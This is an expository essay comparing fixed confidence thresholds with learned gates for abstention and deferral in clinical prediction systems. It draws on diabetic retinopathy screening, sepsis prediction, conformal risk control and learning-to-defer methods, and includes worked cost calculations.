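# Fixed and learned thresholds for abstention in clinical prediction, and the regulatory case for deferral

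## How a clinical prediction system abstains

A clinical prediction system is software that takes data about a patient, such as retinal photographs or a series of blood results, and returns a diagnosis or the probability of one. The system abstains when it gives no prediction for a case or hides the one it has made. Deferral is abstention that passes the case to a named human decision-maker. To select the cases for abstention, developers can apply one cut-off to every patient (a fixed threshold) or train a component to decide case by case (a learned gate). Researchers disagree about which is safer and about whether regulators should require deferral.

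### A patient without a result

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. IDx-DR screens for it in primary care offices without a specialist reviewing the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in any field of medicine.

Suppose a man with diabetes and a cataract comes in for screening. A member of the office staff takes four photographs of his retinas. Before the diagnostic algorithm runs, a separate algorithm takes a few seconds to check the photographs' field of view, focus, colour balance and exposure. The cataract has blurred them, so the operator tries again, and then once more after the software recommends drops to widen the pupils. The photographs are still not good enough, so the system outputs "insufficient image quality" instead of a screening result. Retinal Physician's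 *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) lists two results for good photographs: a referral to an eye care professional, or a negative with advice to rescreen in 12 months.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), the system gave no result for 33 (4%) of the 852 participants whose eyes an independent reading centre had also graded. Ten of those 33 (30%) had more than mild retinopathy, the condition the system is designed to detect, compared with about 24% of the participants who did get a result. Thirty-three people are too few to show that patients without a result were sicker than the rest, but enough to show that they can't be assumed to be free of disease.

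Clinics differ in how they handle patients whose photographs the AI cannot grade. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* describes a programme of 1,052 patients in which staff responded to ungradable photographs by dilating the pupils, taking new photographs and running the AI again, with a manual overread of images as a further stage. Other programmes refer such patients directly, on the grounds that half of them have significant eye disease, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019).

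Adding a human reader may also make patients less likely to follow up. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* reports that 35.5% of patients with a referable result saw an ophthalmologist when AI alone had read their images, compared with 12.0% with human reading and 11.7% with a combination of the two. The researchers suggest that the AI's faster results may explain the gap, but this is a guess because they compared whole workflows and did not test speed separately.

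### Why a model should be able to say "I don't know"

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, made the general argument for building abstention into medical models. They wanted models to have an equivalent of a physician asking a colleague about an odd case. If the software flags an uncertain prediction, a clinician can examine the case more closely or order another blood test, and over time clinicians learn when to rely on the output. A flag could also identify patients unlike anyone in the training data. Their example is a model that locates organs on an MRI scan and is given a scan of a patient with situs inversus, whose organs are mirrored.

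They also distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. A predicted probability near 50% leaves the outcome uncertain, but the estimate itself may also be unstable. To show this, they trained 1,000 versions of a heart disease model on resampled data and looked at two patients whose average predicted risks were 55% and 65%. The predictions varied with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other, a difference that would not be visible from a single risk figure.

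The paper supports its argument with illustrative examples rather than a trial. Its weakest claim is that a properly calibrated model should produce high uncertainty estimates for inputs outside the ranges in its training data. A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% probability have the condition. A model can be calibrated at the hospital that built it but not at another. Kompa and colleagues themselves cite a benchmark in which one popular family of uncertainty methods gave good estimates only on simple datasets once the data had shifted.

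They supported their case with a small survey, which found that four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. That survey is now out of date, since the four papers are from 2016 and 2017 and IDx-DR had its quality check by 2018. Still, *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (2026) calls applications of abstention in medical imaging "comparatively few", and *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that a medical language model often failed to abstain where human annotators would have.

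### Four ways of handing back a case

One form of abstention is to refuse an unusable input, as happened to the man with the cataract. The diagnostic algorithm then produces no disease result. How often this happens depends on how strict the input check is, and strictness varies widely. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) describes a Thai screening study in which quality thresholds excluded between 8% and 39% of images. The software in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) flagged no images as poor, while human quality controllers judged 68 (18.6%) ungradable. The software missed five cases of retinopathy, but only three when the researchers excluded the images the controllers had rejected.

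A system may also examine the input and return "indeterminate". COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis hourly from hospital records, does this when a patient's data look unlike the examples it has stored from development. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, ran it over more than six million prediction windows. It labelled as indeterminate roughly 20% of windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of windows from patients with it. The label cut false alarms considerably. But the developers acknowledge that it is not obvious what a clinician should do differently for an indeterminate patient than for a low-risk one. If clinicians treat both the same way, the abstention does not defer the decision to anyone.

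A system can also abstain by computing a prediction and hiding it from the clinician. The reason to do so would be automation bias, the tendency of users to rely on a system's output instead of looking for themselves. A doctor who sees "71%, low confidence" may remember only the 71%. Kompa and colleagues instead treat abstention as a way to signal doubt, and say the prediction "could still be displayed to the end user". *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* (2024) takes a similar approach, with an "unsure" category that clinicians see and may then disregard. Whether clinicians can disregard a number in front of them is an empirical question that neither paper settles by argument.

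Finally, a system can send the case to a queue for a person to read. This counts as deferral only if someone is responsible for the queue. Two similar designs do not refer cases to a person on the basis of uncertainty. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025), patients whose COMPOSER score falls within a band of high uncertainty go to a language-model tool that weighs 19 possible conditions. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a workflow in which an ophthalmologist read every image the AI called positive and none that it called negative, however doubtful the negative result. This reduced specialist reading for diabetic retinopathy to about 8% of images, and sensitivity fell from 0.917 to 0.884.

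A system can also ask for more information before handing the case to a clinician. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) treats asking and deferring as separate actions for language models, and criticizes earlier tests of abstention for combining them. The distinction matters in practice because a missing lactate value requires a blood test, while an ambiguous scan requires a radiologist.

### Abstention by written rule

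A system can abstain without calculating a probability. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) specifies a system for choosing an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the infection. The system outputs either a class of antibiotic or an explicit abstention, with no ranking and no confidence score. It first checks that the required information is present and consistent. Clinical rules then propose candidate drugs, and a separate set of rules can veto them, for example because a narrower antibiotic would be enough.

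Each abstention carries one of five labels:

- Missing inputs: required clinical information is absent or incomplete.
- Unknown or unquantified risk: the patient has risk factors that the rules cannot assess.
- Conflicting signals: the inputs trigger rules that contradict each other.
- Explicit exclusions: the case falls in a group that the rule writers ruled out beforehand.
- Conservative ambiguity: nothing above applies, but doubt remains and the design prefers silence.

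The labels show a clinician why the system stopped, and the reason often suggests how to fix the problem. A single confidence score combines all five reasons into one number. However, the last label, for leftover doubt, is harder to assign without a score. The system can then detect such doubt only where somebody has written a rule describing it, and the cases that worry clinicians most are those that nobody thought to describe.

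Gárate and colleagues test the design on invented cases with known correct answers. They say the test shows only that the software follows its rules, and they claim no clinical benefit.

### Coverage and selective risk

Most systems do have a score, and then abstention becomes a matter of counting. The accepted cases are those on which the system gives its prediction. Coverage is their share of all cases, and selective risk is the error rate among them. For $N$ patients, let $a_i$ be 1 if the system accepts patient $i$ and 0 if it does not, let $\hat{y}_i$ be the prediction and $y_i$ the truth. Then

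$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i, \qquad \text{Selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i} a_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i \neq y_i\}}{\sum_{i} a_i}.$$

This example uses 1,000 invented patients. For each patient, the system gives a yes-or-no answer and its confidence in that answer. If the confidence is below the cut-off, the system passes the patient to a clinician.

| Confidence required | Accepted cases | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Selective risk | Deferred cases | Deferred though the prediction was right |
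|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 100% | 120 | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 700 | 70% | 35 | 5% | 300 | 215 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 40% | 8 | 2% | 600 | 488 |

Wrong predictions among accepted cases are missed deferrals, and the last column shows the number of needless deferrals. Raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.80 sends 300 patients to clinicians, including 85 whose predictions were wrong, or one in every three or four. The next increase sends another 300, including only 27 whose predictions were wrong.

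The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible cut-off. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2026) recommends reporting a whole curve of this kind, because results at a single threshold cannot be interpreted. A developer can always lower selective risk by accepting fewer patients. The same weakness affects a measure in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), the percentage fall in accepted errors compared with accepting every patient. The invented system scores 71% on this measure at a cut-off of 0.80 and 93% at 0.95, and it would score 100% if it deferred every patient. Selective risk also leaves out deferred patients, whom clinicians can misdiagnose too, whereas team error counts errors in both groups.

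Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that correcting a model's stated probabilities does not change the curve relating the share of patients accepted to the error rate among them, provided the patients stay in the same order of confidence. The correction does change where a cut-off of 0.80 falls on that curve. An overconfident model with this cut-off therefore accepts more patients, and makes more errors among them, than the people who chose the cut-off expected.

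### Where the cut-off comes from

Kompa and colleagues represent a system that can abstain as two functions, $f$ and $g$. The first makes the prediction, and the second gives each patient $x$ a score. The system outputs $f(x)$ if $g(x)$ is at least a threshold $h$, and abstains otherwise. The dispute over fixed and learned rules is about how to choose $g$ and $h$.

In the simplest arrangement, $g$ is the model's own confidence and people choose the cut-off $h$. *R-GCRED* (2026), a framework for depression screening, uses predefined cut-offs. It abstains when the variance of repeated predictions exceeds 0.025 or a measure of supporting evidence falls below 0.30. Together, these cut-offs removed 8.7% of cases. Anyone can read them and object to them. Chow's rule (1957) gives conditions under which a single cut-off is the best possible policy.

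Developers can instead fit $h$ on calibration data from patients held back from training, and then freeze it. COMPOSER's test for indeterminate patients is close to this, since it compares each new patient with a stored collection of earlier ones at a confidence level set beforehand. COMPOSER also has a second threshold, for sounding an alarm, which its developers fixed for live use to catch 80% of sepsis, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024). *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) proposes that software accept a case only under a threshold frozen after validation at outside hospitals. It adds that the statistical guarantees for such thresholds assume new patients resemble the calibration patients, which may not be true at a new hospital.

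Both of these are fixed thresholds. Once in use, the system applies the same number to every patient, whether a committee chose it or an algorithm computed it.

With a learned gate, training produces $g$ itself, or an $h$ that varies with the patient or the clinician. Rabanser describes SelectiveNet, a 2019 neural network design that has one output for the diagnosis and another for whether to accept the case, and trains the two together. Its training objective rewards low error on accepted cases and penalises coverage below a target, because otherwise the network could do well by accepting almost no cases. According to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), learning-to-defer methods also account for the human expert's accuracy and the cost of a review.

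A learned gate usually still compares a number with a cut-off, but it can treat two equally confident predictions differently. Suppose a model is 82% confident about each of two patients, but one patient's photograph comes from a camera on which the model has often been wrong. A fixed threshold on confidence must accept both predictions or defer both, whereas a learned gate can defer only the one from that camera, if its training data contained enough of the model's mistakes on that camera.

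## The case for a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold looks crude in the camera example because the model's 82% is wrong for one of the two patients. If each prediction really had an 82% chance of being right, and a mistake would do equal harm to either patient, there would be no reason to treat them differently. The theoretical case for fixed thresholds starts from the fact that, when the probabilities are correct and the stakes are the same for every patient, no case-by-case rule can do better than a single cut-off.

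### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957 for character recognition, and returned to it in a 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Suppose that an error costs 1, a correct prediction costs nothing and an abstention costs $c$. For a patient with data $x$, let $p_{\max}(x)$ be the probability of the most likely diagnosis. If the system predicts that diagnosis, it will be wrong with probability $1 - p_{\max}(x)$, which is therefore the expected cost of predicting. Abstaining costs $c$ whatever the patient has. Predicting is at least as cheap when

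$$1 - p_{\max}(x) \le c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p_{\max}(x) \ge 1 - c.$$

If an abstention does a tenth as much harm as an error, the system should predict only when it is at least 90% sure. This rule picks the option with the lower expected harm for each patient, so no other rule that uses the same data can have a lower average harm across all patients.

With two possible diagnoses, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error.

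Under a fixed threshold, the patient's age, the camera and the hospital affect the decision to abstain only through $p_{\max}(x)$. If $p_{\max}(x)$ equals the probability that the prediction is correct given everything in $x$, a learned gate that uses $x$ can't predict failures any better.

### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

Chow's rule in this form assigns the same loss to every error, which a screening programme would not do. Suppose instead that the loss is 20 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral, and let $p$ be the patient's probability of disease. The expected loss is then $20p$ for an output of "no disease", $1 - p$ for "disease" and 0.5 for a deferral. "No disease" is at least as good as deferring when $20p \le 0.5$, or $p \le 0.025$, and "disease" is when $1 - p \le 0.5$, or $p \ge 0.5$. The system defers when $p$ is between 0.025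 and 0.5.

| Probability of disease | Cost of "no disease" | Cost of "disease" | Cost of deferral | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.50 | "No disease" |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Deferral |
| 0.30 | 6.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Deferral |
| 0.60 | 12.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | "Disease" |

In general, the lower cut-off is the ratio of the loss from a deferral to the loss from a missed disease, and the upper cut-off is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from a deferral to the loss from a false alarm.

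A single cut-off on confidence would reverse the correct decisions for two of these patients. The system should defer at $p = 0.10$, even though the model's confidence that the patient is healthy is 90%. It should go ahead at $p = 0.60$, where the model's confidence that the patient is ill is only 60%, because a false alarm does little harm.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2018), in *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift*, similarly object that a cut-off on the probability of the top class suits a developer who wants accuracy, but health services usually set other targets, such as the UK diabetic eye screening standard of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. In a simulation with one sick patient for every nine healthy ones, they found that the best cases to abstain on changed considerably with the measure they were trying to improve. To raise sensitivity at a given specificity,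 they look for the interval of predicted probabilities whose removal helps most, and this interval need not contain 0.5. I take this as an argument against putting the deferral zone in the wrong place, since the corrected zone is still one pair of numbers for everyone.

The costs are harder to defend. The 20, 1 and 0.5 above are invented, and the costs used in real systems often have little more basis. The depression-screening framework *R-GCRED* uses a 2:1 ratio between a missed case and a false alarm, which its developers describe as an experimental penalty, not an established clinical or economic cost. The choice matters because halving the cost of a missed disease from 20 to 10 doubles the lower cut-off to 0.05.

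### Choosing a cut-off to meet an error limit

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the need for costs, noting that people often cannot put meaningful numbers on them. Their example is the cost of an autopilot disengaging. In their procedure, the user instead chooses the highest acceptable error rate among accepted cases, $r^*$, and the acceptable chance $\delta$ of exceeding it. The procedure also needs a trained model, a confidence score and a set of labelled cases held back from training.

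1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle case as a trial cut-off, and count the errors among the cases that it accepts.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, to allow for luck in the sample.
4. If the bound is below $r^*$, try a lower cut-off, which accepts more cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time. With $m$ labelled cases this takes about $\log_2 m$ rounds.

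The bound in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. If the trial cut-off accepts $n$ cases and $e$ of them are wrong, the bound is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^{j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of rounds. In words, if the true error rate were as high as $b$, a sample with so few errors would turn up with probability only $\delta/k$. The division by $k$ is there because a procedure that tries many cut-offs has many chances to find one that looks good by luck.

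The invented system from the previous section shows how much this allowance raises the bound. At a cut-off of 0.95, it accepted 400 of 1,000 patients and was wrong on eight of them, or 2%. With $\delta$ at 5%, the bound for that cut-off alone is about 3.6%. A search over 1,000 patients takes ten rounds, and dividing the 5% among them raises the bound to about 4.6%. So a hospital that saw a 2% error rate could promise no better than 4.6%. To promise a lower rate, it would have to label more patients or accept fewer.

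The guarantee is that the selective risk exceeds $r^*$ with probability less than $\delta$, taken over the random draw of the labelled set. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on photographs of everyday objects with $\delta$ at 0.1%. On a set with ten kinds of object, their network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it classified everything. With a 1% limit, it accepted 79% of new images and was wrong about 0.92% of those. On a harder set with a hundred kinds, it accepted only 21% with a 2% limit. The error rate on new images stayed under the calculated bound in every reported run. But they made the new images by splitting one collection at random, so these were bound to resemble the images used to set the cut-off.

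Later methods extend the idea to other kinds of error. According to Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Learn then Test (2021) turns the choice of a cut-off into a multiple-testing problem. The developer assumes that each candidate cut-off breaks the limit, and may use one only if the data give strong enough evidence against that assumption after a correction for the number of candidates.

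Conformal risk control works differently. It gives each case a loss between 0 and 1, and chooses a setting $\theta$, where a higher $\theta$ means more caution. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives the original rule for $n$ calibration cases and a limit $\alpha$ on the average loss. Let $L(\theta)$ be the total loss of the calibration cases at setting $\theta$. The rule picks the lowest $\theta$ for which

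$$\frac{L(\theta) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 in the numerator accounts for the possibility that the next patient has the worst possible loss. Suppose a hospital wants the system to wrongly clear at most 1% of its patients, and has 999 calibration patients. The rule requires the number of wrongly cleared patients plus one, divided by 1,000, to be at most 0.01, so the hospital picks the least cautious cut-off that wrongly clears no more than nine of the 999.

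This works because a more cautious cut-off can only reduce the number of patients whom the system wrongly clears. Selective risk, the error rate among the remaining cases, can go up with a higher cut-off, because the cut-off removes right predictions along with wrong ones. Angelopoulos notes that the original method can then fail arbitrarily badly. If a hospital applied the formula above to selective risk, the guarantee would not hold.

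His replacement picks the lowest cut-off at which the error rate among accepted calibration cases is within $\alpha$, and then charges for instability:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) \ \ge\ 1 - \alpha - \frac{2\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of places the cut-off can move along the sorted list of patients when the developer removes one patient from the data. With 999 calibration patients, a 5% limit and an average $K$ of 5, the last term is just under one percentage point, so the guaranteed accuracy is about 94% instead of 95%. $K$ stays small when confidence ranks the patients well, and can grow when the error rate stays near the limit over a long stretch of the list. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, find that when the developer chooses from a grid of $m$ cut-offs, the excess over the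 limit shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, so four times as many calibration patients would halve it.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound limits the risk, with high probability, at the cut-off the hospital actually uses. Conformal risk control limits the average risk over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. The first guarantee is more useful to a single hospital, which draws only one calibration set. Neither limits how many patients the system defers, although *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) proposes a two-stage method that controls coverage as well as risk among accepted cases. Both guarantees also average over patients, so a system can meet its limit overall and still be badly wrong about a rare disease.

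### If the patients change

All these guarantees assume that new patients come from the same population as the calibration patients. Alexandari and colleagues describe a common way for this assumption to fail, called label shift, in which a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in the patients who have it. In their example, a classifier is developed when 0.01% of people have a disease, and after an outbreak it starts to label 1% of patients positive. Without a correction for the shift, nobody can tell which of those diagnoses to trust.

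Suppose a model's probabilities are correct when 5% of patients have the disease, and the share then rises to 20%. The odds of disease before any test rise from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75, and by Bayes' rule each patient's odds should rise by the same factor. The system in the earlier example clears patients whose predicted probability is at most 0.025. A patient at that cut-off now has a real probability of about 0.11, so the expected cost of clearing them is about 2.2, more than four times the cost of a deferral.

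Defenders of fixed thresholds can fairly reply that the costs have not changed, so 0.025 and 0.5 are still the right cut-offs for correct probabilities. The hospital can either correct the model's outputs for the new prevalence or leave them alone and move the cut-offs to about 0.005 and 0.17, which produces the same decisions. Either change takes simple arithmetic and no retraining, but someone must first notice the outbreak and estimate the new prevalence.

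### Reading a cut-off from past decisions

Developers can also infer a threshold from clinicians' past decisions, without having to agree on how harmful each kind of error is. Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) tried this with statins, which lower cholesterol, in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*. They studied 4,705 patients at Stanford Medicine who had a cholesterol test between 2009 and 2013 and had neither diabetes nor a history of atherosclerotic disease. Doctors prescribed a statin to 1,045 of them (22.2%) within 180 days.

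For each patient, the researchers calculated a 10-year risk of atherosclerotic disease with a standard formula. They then fitted a curve that relates this risk to the probability of treatment:

$$P(\text{statin}) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta_1 \log(\text{risk}) + \beta_2\big).$$

Setting a cut-off still requires someone to choose a point on this curve. The curve reaches 50% at a risk of 23.0%, where doctors as a group seem indifferent between treating and not treating. It reaches 22.2%, the overall treatment rate, at a risk of 3.6%. The same prescribing data therefore give two cut-offs that differ by a factor of about six.

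Although Patel and colleagues say that the 3.6% figure has no interpretation in decision theory, a cut-off of 23.0% would exclude most of the patients these doctors chose to treat, whose median risk was 6.1%. Both figures were nevertheless stable, at 3.9% and 23.7% among 23,291 patients seen after 2013. They are also close to the cut-offs of 5%, 7.5% and 20% in published guidelines.

These cut-offs are for treatment, not abstention, but the researchers draw a parallel between the two. In a 1980 theory of clinical decisions, a doctor leaves patients untreated below one probability of disease, treats them above a higher one, and orders more tests in between. The rule with 0.025 and 0.5 has the same structure. Patel and colleagues suggest that a patient whose risk falls between two inferred cut-offs may likewise need more information, and a system could defer such patients. However, the records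 show only who received a prescription, not when a doctor wanted a second opinion, which a deferral cut-off would need to capture.

The researchers also warn that doctors may not know the latest evidence or may treat some groups worse than others, and that a cut-off copied from their behaviour could make these faults permanent. Inferring a cut-off is also difficult once doctors use a risk calculator, because their prescriptions partly follow its advice and the inferred cut-off would partly reflect the calculator's own. *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* (2024) applies the same 50% rule to drugs that prevent blood clots, at Cleveland Clinic hospitals where doctors had a calculator built into the records system. Some doctors declined to use it, and the researchers compared prescribing with and without it.

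### One number to inspect, move and freeze

One reason hospitals may prefer a fixed threshold, which has little to do with optimality, is that a committee can understand it. With a lower cut-off of 0.025, one in 40 of the patients the system only just clears has the disease, and a clinician who thinks that is too many can object. This only works when the score is a probability. R-GCRED also uses a cut-off of 0.025, but applies it to the variance of repeated predictions, and I doubt many clinicians could say whether that is strict or lax.

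A hospital can also move the cut-offs without changing the model. Suppose a clinic loses one of its two specialists, and the cost of a deferral rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The formulas above then give cut-offs of 0.04 and 0.2, so the system clears more patients, raises more alarms and defers fewer cases. A gate trained on the old costs would usually need retraining.

Fixed thresholds are also easy to freeze. R-GCRED's cut-offs were chosen on development data and fixed before each held-out test, so the test measured the exact rule that had been set. A developer can also freeze the weights of a learned gate, but fixed thresholds are easier to check afterwards. An auditor can compare two numbers with the approved values and see what any change would do, which matters for controlling changes after a regulator has approved a system.

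### When confidence ranks patients wrongly

The argument so far assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model gives a patient a 2% chance of disease when the real chance is 6%. The system clears the patient at an expected loss of 1.2, when deferring would have had a loss of 0.5. If the model understates risk in the same way for everyone, a developer can correct its outputs using calibration data. The correction is harder when the model is well calibrated overall but not for particular diseases.

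Such a correction also does not fix a bad ranking, which Rabanser lists as one of five sources of the gap between a real system and the best possible one. If a model assigns higher confidence to its mistakes than to its correct answers, no confidence cut-off will separate them.

Ranking samples by uncertainty makes abstention useful. *Continuous noninvasive blood gas estimation in critically ill pediatric patients* describes a system that gives no estimate when its uncertainty is above a cut-off. The system's developers chose the cut-off by plotting performance against the abstention rate on the data used to build the model. Abstaining on the most uncertain samples improved accuracy, but abstaining on the same share of samples at random did not.

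Doku shows that raising the cut-off never lowers accuracy among accepted cases if and only if there is no "inversion zone", a band of confidence in which the system is right more often than it is above the band. Accuracy above the band's lower edge is a weighted average of accuracy inside the band and accuracy above it, so rejecting the cases in the band lowers accuracy if the system was more accurate there. Suppose a system is correct for 90 of 100 patients with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, but for only 80 of the 100 patients above 0.9. Raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 sends the first 100 patients to clinicians and lowers the system's accuracy on the cases it accepts from 85% to 80%.

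Doku admits that the conditions are simple, and that they "essentially require that confidence means what it should". For a developer, the theorem adds little to the definition of a good score. The practical advice that comes with it is more useful and takes almost no effort to follow: before using a cut-off, developers should sort held-out patients into bands of confidence and check that accuracy rises from each band to the next.

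### The price in coverage

A confidence score can pass this check and still leave most of the work to people. Doku applied the check to 10,000 hospital stays in MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records. The model sorted each stay into one of 12 care pathways to help decide which requests for treatment approval need manual review. Accuracy rose through all five confidence bands, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest, and the stated confidence was fairly well calibrated.

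| Cut-off | Coverage | Accuracy among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 38.7% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

At a cut-off of 0.4, the system handles about 2,300 of 10,000 stays and gets about 820 of them wrong, an accuracy of about 64%, which Doku calls too low for clinical use. At 0.8, it makes only about 21 errors, but it handles about 300 stays and people have to review the other 9,700. A hospital that bought the system to save work would save very little at 3% coverage.

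I don't think the threshold explains most of this. The model is right in only a third of cases when it answers all of them, so no abstention rule could find many correct predictions to keep. Geifman and El-Yaniv's network, which classified 93.5% of its images correctly, could answer for 79% of them while meeting a 1% error limit. The MIMIC-IV task also differs considerably from diagnosis, because an algorithm, not a doctor, derived the 12 pathways from the records. I think the figures show that a well-behaved score does not guarantee useful coverage.

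How many cases a model must defer also depends on which errors matter. *Radiological age assessment based on clavicle ossification in CT* compared a model that estimates a person's age from a scan of the collarbone with an optimistic estimate of a human reader's performance. To do better than the reader, the model had to abstain on more than 14.7% of scans when judged by its 90th-percentile error, and on more than 82.9% when judged by its largest error. A hospital that is more concerned about one very large error than many small ones will therefore have to defer far more cases.

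Doku's least favourable result for fixed thresholds comes from predicting film ratings over time. He trained a model on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, with a confidence score based on how many ratings each user and film already had. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of predictions lowered the typical error slightly, from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points. Abstaining on 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than never abstaining. The score identified users with little history but not users whose tastes had changed. When Doku kept the score and reset the threshold on more recent ratings, the error did not improve (1.032 on average at 15% abstention, against 1.028 with the old threshold).

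This limits the claim that a hospital can keep a fixed threshold current by moving it. Moving the cut-off works after an outbreak, when every patient's odds rise together and their order stays the same, but it cannot correct an order that has become wrong. Doku did much better with a different score, the disagreement among five models trained from different random starts, which lowered the error from 1.024 to 1.001 at 25% abstention. He still used a fixed threshold, but applied it to a better measure. This evidence all comes from one set of film ratings, as he acknowledges, and hospital data may drift in other ways.

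Doku also uses these ratings to argue against learned rules. He trained a classifier to recognise predictions with unusually large errors, and its chance of ranking a large error above an ordinary one fell from 71% to 62% on later data (guessing would give 50%). But in another of his tests on the same later ratings, abstaining based on a learned predictor of large errors worked better than abstaining based on the count of past ratings. At 25% abstention, the learned predictor lowered the error to 1.016, while the count raised it to 1.035.

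## The case for a learned gate

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention. But a clinician still has to diagnose each deferred patient, so the harm from deferring depends on how likely the clinician is to misdiagnose that patient. A cut-off on the model's confidence does not take this into account. Supporters of learned gates argue that the system should decide whether to defer by comparing the model with the clinician on each case.

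### The better reader for each case

Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model is right about a patient with data $x$, and $h(x)$ the probability that the clinician would be. If every error does equal harm and the clinician's time costs nothing, the team makes the fewest errors when the system defers if

$$h(x) > m(x).$$

Like Chow's rule, this picks the option with the lower expected loss for each patient. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil et al., 2026) generalizes the rule by adding a fee, $\beta$, for consulting an expert. The system then defers only if $h(x) - \beta > m(x)$.

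Suppose that a hospital uses a cut-off of 0.80 and sees these two patients:

| | Model's chance of being right | Clinician's chance of being right | What the cut-off does | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.70 | 0.60 | Defers | Predict |
| Patient B | 0.85 | 0.97 | Predicts | Defer |

With 100 patients like A and 100 like B, the cut-off results in 55 errors, 40 by clinicians and 15 by the model. The better choices result in 33. No cut-off can achieve this, because any cut-off low enough to keep patient A also keeps patient B. The hospital would do better even by accepting all 200 predictions (45 errors) or deferring all 200 patients (43 errors) than by using a cut-off of 0.80.

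Patients like A exist because some cases are hard for everyone. A faint shadow on an X-ray, for example, may be harder for a radiologist to interpret than for the model to classify. Patients like B exist because clinicians often have information that the model doesn't, such as what the patient told them.

If clinicians were 80% accurate for every kind of patient, the rule would defer whenever $m(x)$ was below 0.80, which is a fixed threshold. So a learned gate can do better than a well-chosen cut-off on correct probabilities only if clinicians' accuracy varies between patients in a way that the data can predict.

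### How developers train a gate

One method is to train a second function alongside the classifier. *Generalized Learning with Rejection for Classification and Regression Problems* (2019) builds on work by Cortes and colleagues from 2016 and trains two neural networks at the same time, a prediction model $f$ and a rejection model $r$. The system accepts a case when $r(x)$ is above zero. *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (2019) gives the loss that such a pair should minimise:

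$$\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x) > 0\} + c\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x) \le 0\}.$$

An accepted case has a loss of 1 if the prediction is wrong, and a rejected case has a loss of $c$. This loss jumps between values, but training needs one that changes smoothly, so developers minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. The gate can use everything in $x$, but $c$ is the same for every patient, so training gives the gate no information about the clinician.

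Geifman and El-Yaniv's *SelectiveNet* (2019) has the same limitation, with its target coverage in place of the cost $c$. It has one output for the diagnosis and another for acceptance, and it accepts a case when the acceptance output is above 0.5. A third output makes its own predictions during training. According to *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023), without this third output the network would overfit to the fraction of training cases it was going to accept, having focused on them before it had learned the basic features of the images.

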